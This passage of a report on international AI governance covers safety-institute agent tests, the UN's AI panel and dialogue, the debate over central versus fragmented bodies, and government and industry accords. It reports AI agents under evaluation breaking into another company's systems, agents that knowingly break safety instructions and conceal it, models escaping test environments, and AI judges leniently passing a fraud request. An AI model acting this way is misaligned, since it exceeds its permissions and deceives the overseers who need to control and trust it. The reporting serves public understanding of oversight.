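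The larger, closed-weights model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 per cent depending on the language. The smaller, open-weights model averaged 23 per cent. In an earlier exercise that involved only conversation, some pass rates reached about 99 per cent.

These figures count incompetence as well as dangerous behaviour. Refusing an innocent task counted as a failure, and so did being unable to use the tools in the accident-prone group. Agents failed about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks in English because they could not carry them out. The testers also ran each combination of model and language only once, and a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks.

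The findings about the two AI judges are more useful. One disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Both were usually too lenient. When an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, the judges classed the request as harmless. They tended to disagree with people most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a company that relies on AI judges may overlook failures that affect speakers of those languages.

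No developer had to act on these findings. Customers could not put pressure on developers either, because Seah and colleagues identify the models only by letters. Their stated purpose was to improve testing methods.

Control within the network is also less evenly spread than membership. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traced what each institute did in the three joint exercises published so far, and separated authority over a test's design from authority over the computers and model access it needs. In all three, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

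Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks in the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Canada is wealthy, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation, and the documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. The Kenyan staff who were well placed to notice an AI judge misreading Kiswahili did not control the judge. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

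### The UN's panel and its dialogue

The UN bodies have much wider membership. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military uses of AI.

The Panel has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They produce an annual report and shorter briefs. Both must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments how to respond.

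Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the Panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and Russia voted in favour. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach and said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Her objection matters because the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15 per cent, according to the Panel's preliminary report of July 2026, as covered in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

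The first brief of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, summarised in its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), examined an incident from the summer of 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI that had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In this incident, all three conditions occurred together outside a laboratory. The Panel thought that OpenAI's case showed neglect of basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

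The brief came out on 21 September, within months of the incident, which is quick for an international body. Its influence depends on whether people trust the Panel, since nobody has to follow its advice.

In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) doubt that the Panel has yet earned that trust. The preliminary report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts, conditions or declarations of members' interests. It warned against letting developers assess their own systems, yet relied heavily on evidence from developers. It also presented a broad consensus and hardly showed where the 40 experts disagreed. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. They also asked whether governments could edit the Panel's findings, as they edit the UN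 climate panel's summaries line by line. In a September press release, the Panel stated that its findings need no UN approval, which partly answers that question.

The Global Dialogue is an annual conference of up to two days, open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It makes no rules, but two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of the discussions. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Other counts of participants exceed 4,000.

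The co-chairs saw four areas of emerging agreement. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first two are that AI is promising if people weigh its risks, and that countries differ greatly in their capacity to develop and govern it, which hardly anyone could dispute. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), written by legal scholars, found less agreement in the delegations' statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The statements offered little on where governments should deal with AI that threatens peace. The most promising common ground was universal access to AI, which would help people who have none but would not make frontier models safer.

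Even this openness has limits. In the same week, the UN launched a separate AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that civil society and academic researchers have no seats on it.

The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement where both bodies originated, and the General Assembly may then decide whether either body continues.

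### One central body or several

Scholars were debating how many institutions should govern AI before any of these existed. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and security agreements.

They saw political power as an advantage of a single body. If one organisation sets the rules, rivals cannot easily contradict or overrule them. A single body also makes it harder to forum shop, that is, to take an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the desired answer. In the 1980s, for example, rich countries that wanted stronger patent and copyright rules moved the subject from the UN's intellectual property agency to trade negotiations, where they had more leverage.

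A single body makes participation cheaper, because a small country can afford to send diplomats to one set of meetings but perhaps not to ten. However, an organisation that wants every country to join may have to weaken its rules until every country will accept them.

Slow negotiation is an argument against a single body. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months to complete the round of trade talks that began in 1986. Ninety-one months is longer than the slowest schedule in Gan's model of racing AI labs.

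The effect of decentralisation on regulatory capture is less clear. With several regulators, a company has to capture each of them to have the influence that capturing a single global regulator would give it. But several small bodies may each have few staff and little public attention, which makes each one easier to capture. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation, but that locking in a poor one could be worse. They advised watching whether separate institutions learned to coordinate.

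Later authors have mostly disagreed about how urgent the problem is. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want a coalition led by the United States and China to cap the scale of AI training and track chips to verify compliance. EJIL: Talk! favours a forum that connects existing bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, so that governments can compare their rules and make some of them compatible. Komaitis's proposal to link national expertise is similar.

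Events since 2024 support some of the worries about having several bodies. The United States rejected the UN Panel, stayed in the smaller network of institutes, and then arranged its own accord with American companies. It gave reasons for distrusting the UN, but a government that can choose among forums can avoid any that would constrain it. However, a single UN body might have done nothing. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible". Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, reports that at the first Dialogue she urged governments to protect children from AI without waiting for such agreement.

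How much a missing country matters depends on the task. Ten institutes can usefully share test methods even if an eleventh country stays away. But if one country with enough chips stayed out of a limit on training, it could keep training and leave the others behind. The case for central authority is therefore strongest where the necessary countries are hardest to bring in.

### What a panel of experts thought in 2023

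From 15 November to 31 December 2023, the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, ran a survey asking people to rate an ownerless network against more centralised designs. The survey used a Delphi method, in which participants see one another's comments and can revise their answers. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in, but about a third of them answered no questions.

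In one question, 187 people rated how effective "a decentralized emergence of AGI that no one owns" would be, through the interactions of many developers "like SingularityNet", with the Internet given as a comparison. Of these, 45 per cent rated the design's effectiveness high or very high, 30 per cent thought it evenly balanced, and 25 per cent rated it low or very low. The other designs scored about the same.

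| Proposed design | Rated high or very high |
|---|---|
| A multi-stakeholder body that works with narrow AI systems to carry out its rules | 51% |
| A UN agency for AGI, with some tasks left to other UN and trade bodies | 47% |
| AGI that emerges from many developers and that no one owns | 45% |
| The most powerful chips kept in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for AGI and for narrower AI | 41% |

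The ranking means little. Even if the 187 had been a random sample, each percentage would have a margin of error of about seven points, which is more than the gap between the ownerless network and any rival. Respondents also rated each design instead of choosing one, and the five scores add up to 226 per cent, so many people must have rated several designs highly.

Participants disagreed about a proposed UN agency. One trusted private competition more than public regulation and asked who would regulate the regulators. Others pointed out that the UN had failed to stop nuclear proliferation or enforce pledges on greenhouse gases. A supporter called the UN the only feasible place for the whole world to cooperate on AI. Another participant warned that developers could build AGI in secret, which is a problem for every design in the table. Someone else doubted both the UN and national governments,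 and thought that trade blocs and military alliances had the most leverage.

Most participants also wanted an off switch for AGI, which is hard to reconcile with an ownerless network. When they rated features of a UN licensing system, 70 per cent gave one of the two highest scores to the ability to turn off an AGI that broke its operating rules, a larger share than for any other feature listed. A few worried that attackers might misuse the switch and suggested turning off only parts of the system. The question about ownerless AGI did not cover who would hold a switch, or how the owners of thousands of computers would agree to use it.

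The survey has other weaknesses. The Millennium Project recruited participants through its own branches and contacts, participation was voluntary, and 76 per cent of those who stated their gender were men. Participants could read each other's comments, so their judgements lacked the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. The question also did not specify what the network should be effective at, such as producing AGI, preventing accidents or sharing the benefits. Participants were giving opinions about a network that did not exist, and they answered before SingularityNET merged with Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, so they could not take account of the votes and the lawsuit that followed.

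The Millennium Project's later work has favoured central institutions. In 2025 its head, Jerome Glenn, chaired an expert panel for a council of former presidents of the General Assembly. The panel asked the UN to consider a global observatory for AGI, an international certification system, a framework convention and a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI. The 2024 report had recommended that such an agency be able to govern decentralised AGI as well as systems that companies and governments own.

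### A call from governments and an accord with companies

Finland and Norway launched an appeal for something stronger on the day the UN Panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), opened with 22 signatures from leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The text stayed open for others to join, and Komaitis counted more than 30 countries.

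The signatories call on companies to adopt mandatory testing and give independent evaluators enough access to assess risks. They also want every region to have access to expertise. They ask UN members to explore a new institution that would bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The call does not settle the hardest parts, which are how to define the thresholds and what the states should do after they convene. A company that voluntarily makes testing mandatory can also drop the requirement later, unless a government puts it into law.

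Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, would personally like a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), he explains that he left the body's form open to avoid putting off people with reservations about the UN. Such inspections would be realistic as long as frontier training depends on large data centres. But the organisers of the 22-country call for oversight chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, so the institution they describe could check how companies test their models without limiting how fast they build them.

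The United States, China, Britain and France are not among the original signatories, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. About 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest clusters is in the United States and China, according to the UN Panel. The signatories still have some leverage, because frontier companies want to sell to their citizens. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global treaty would take years, and that the European Union and the United States could already hold leading companies to account by enforcing existing laws. He wants executives to face prison or their companies to face fines in the billions.

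Eight days after the call, the White House took the opposite route. Its accord includes most of the leading American developers, so it covers far more frontier AI development than the Finnish and Norwegian text does. The companies promise to make sure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This was pressing because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models escaped their test environments, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports.

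President Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding", and its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord does not settle who will choose the outside auditors or what standards they will apply. If each company picks its own auditor, one that finds serious faults may lose the contract. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but reserved no place for the public, other governments or the network of institutes that had just written guidance on testing.

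*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November in Paris, leading AI companies joined Finland, other governments and researchers in pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.
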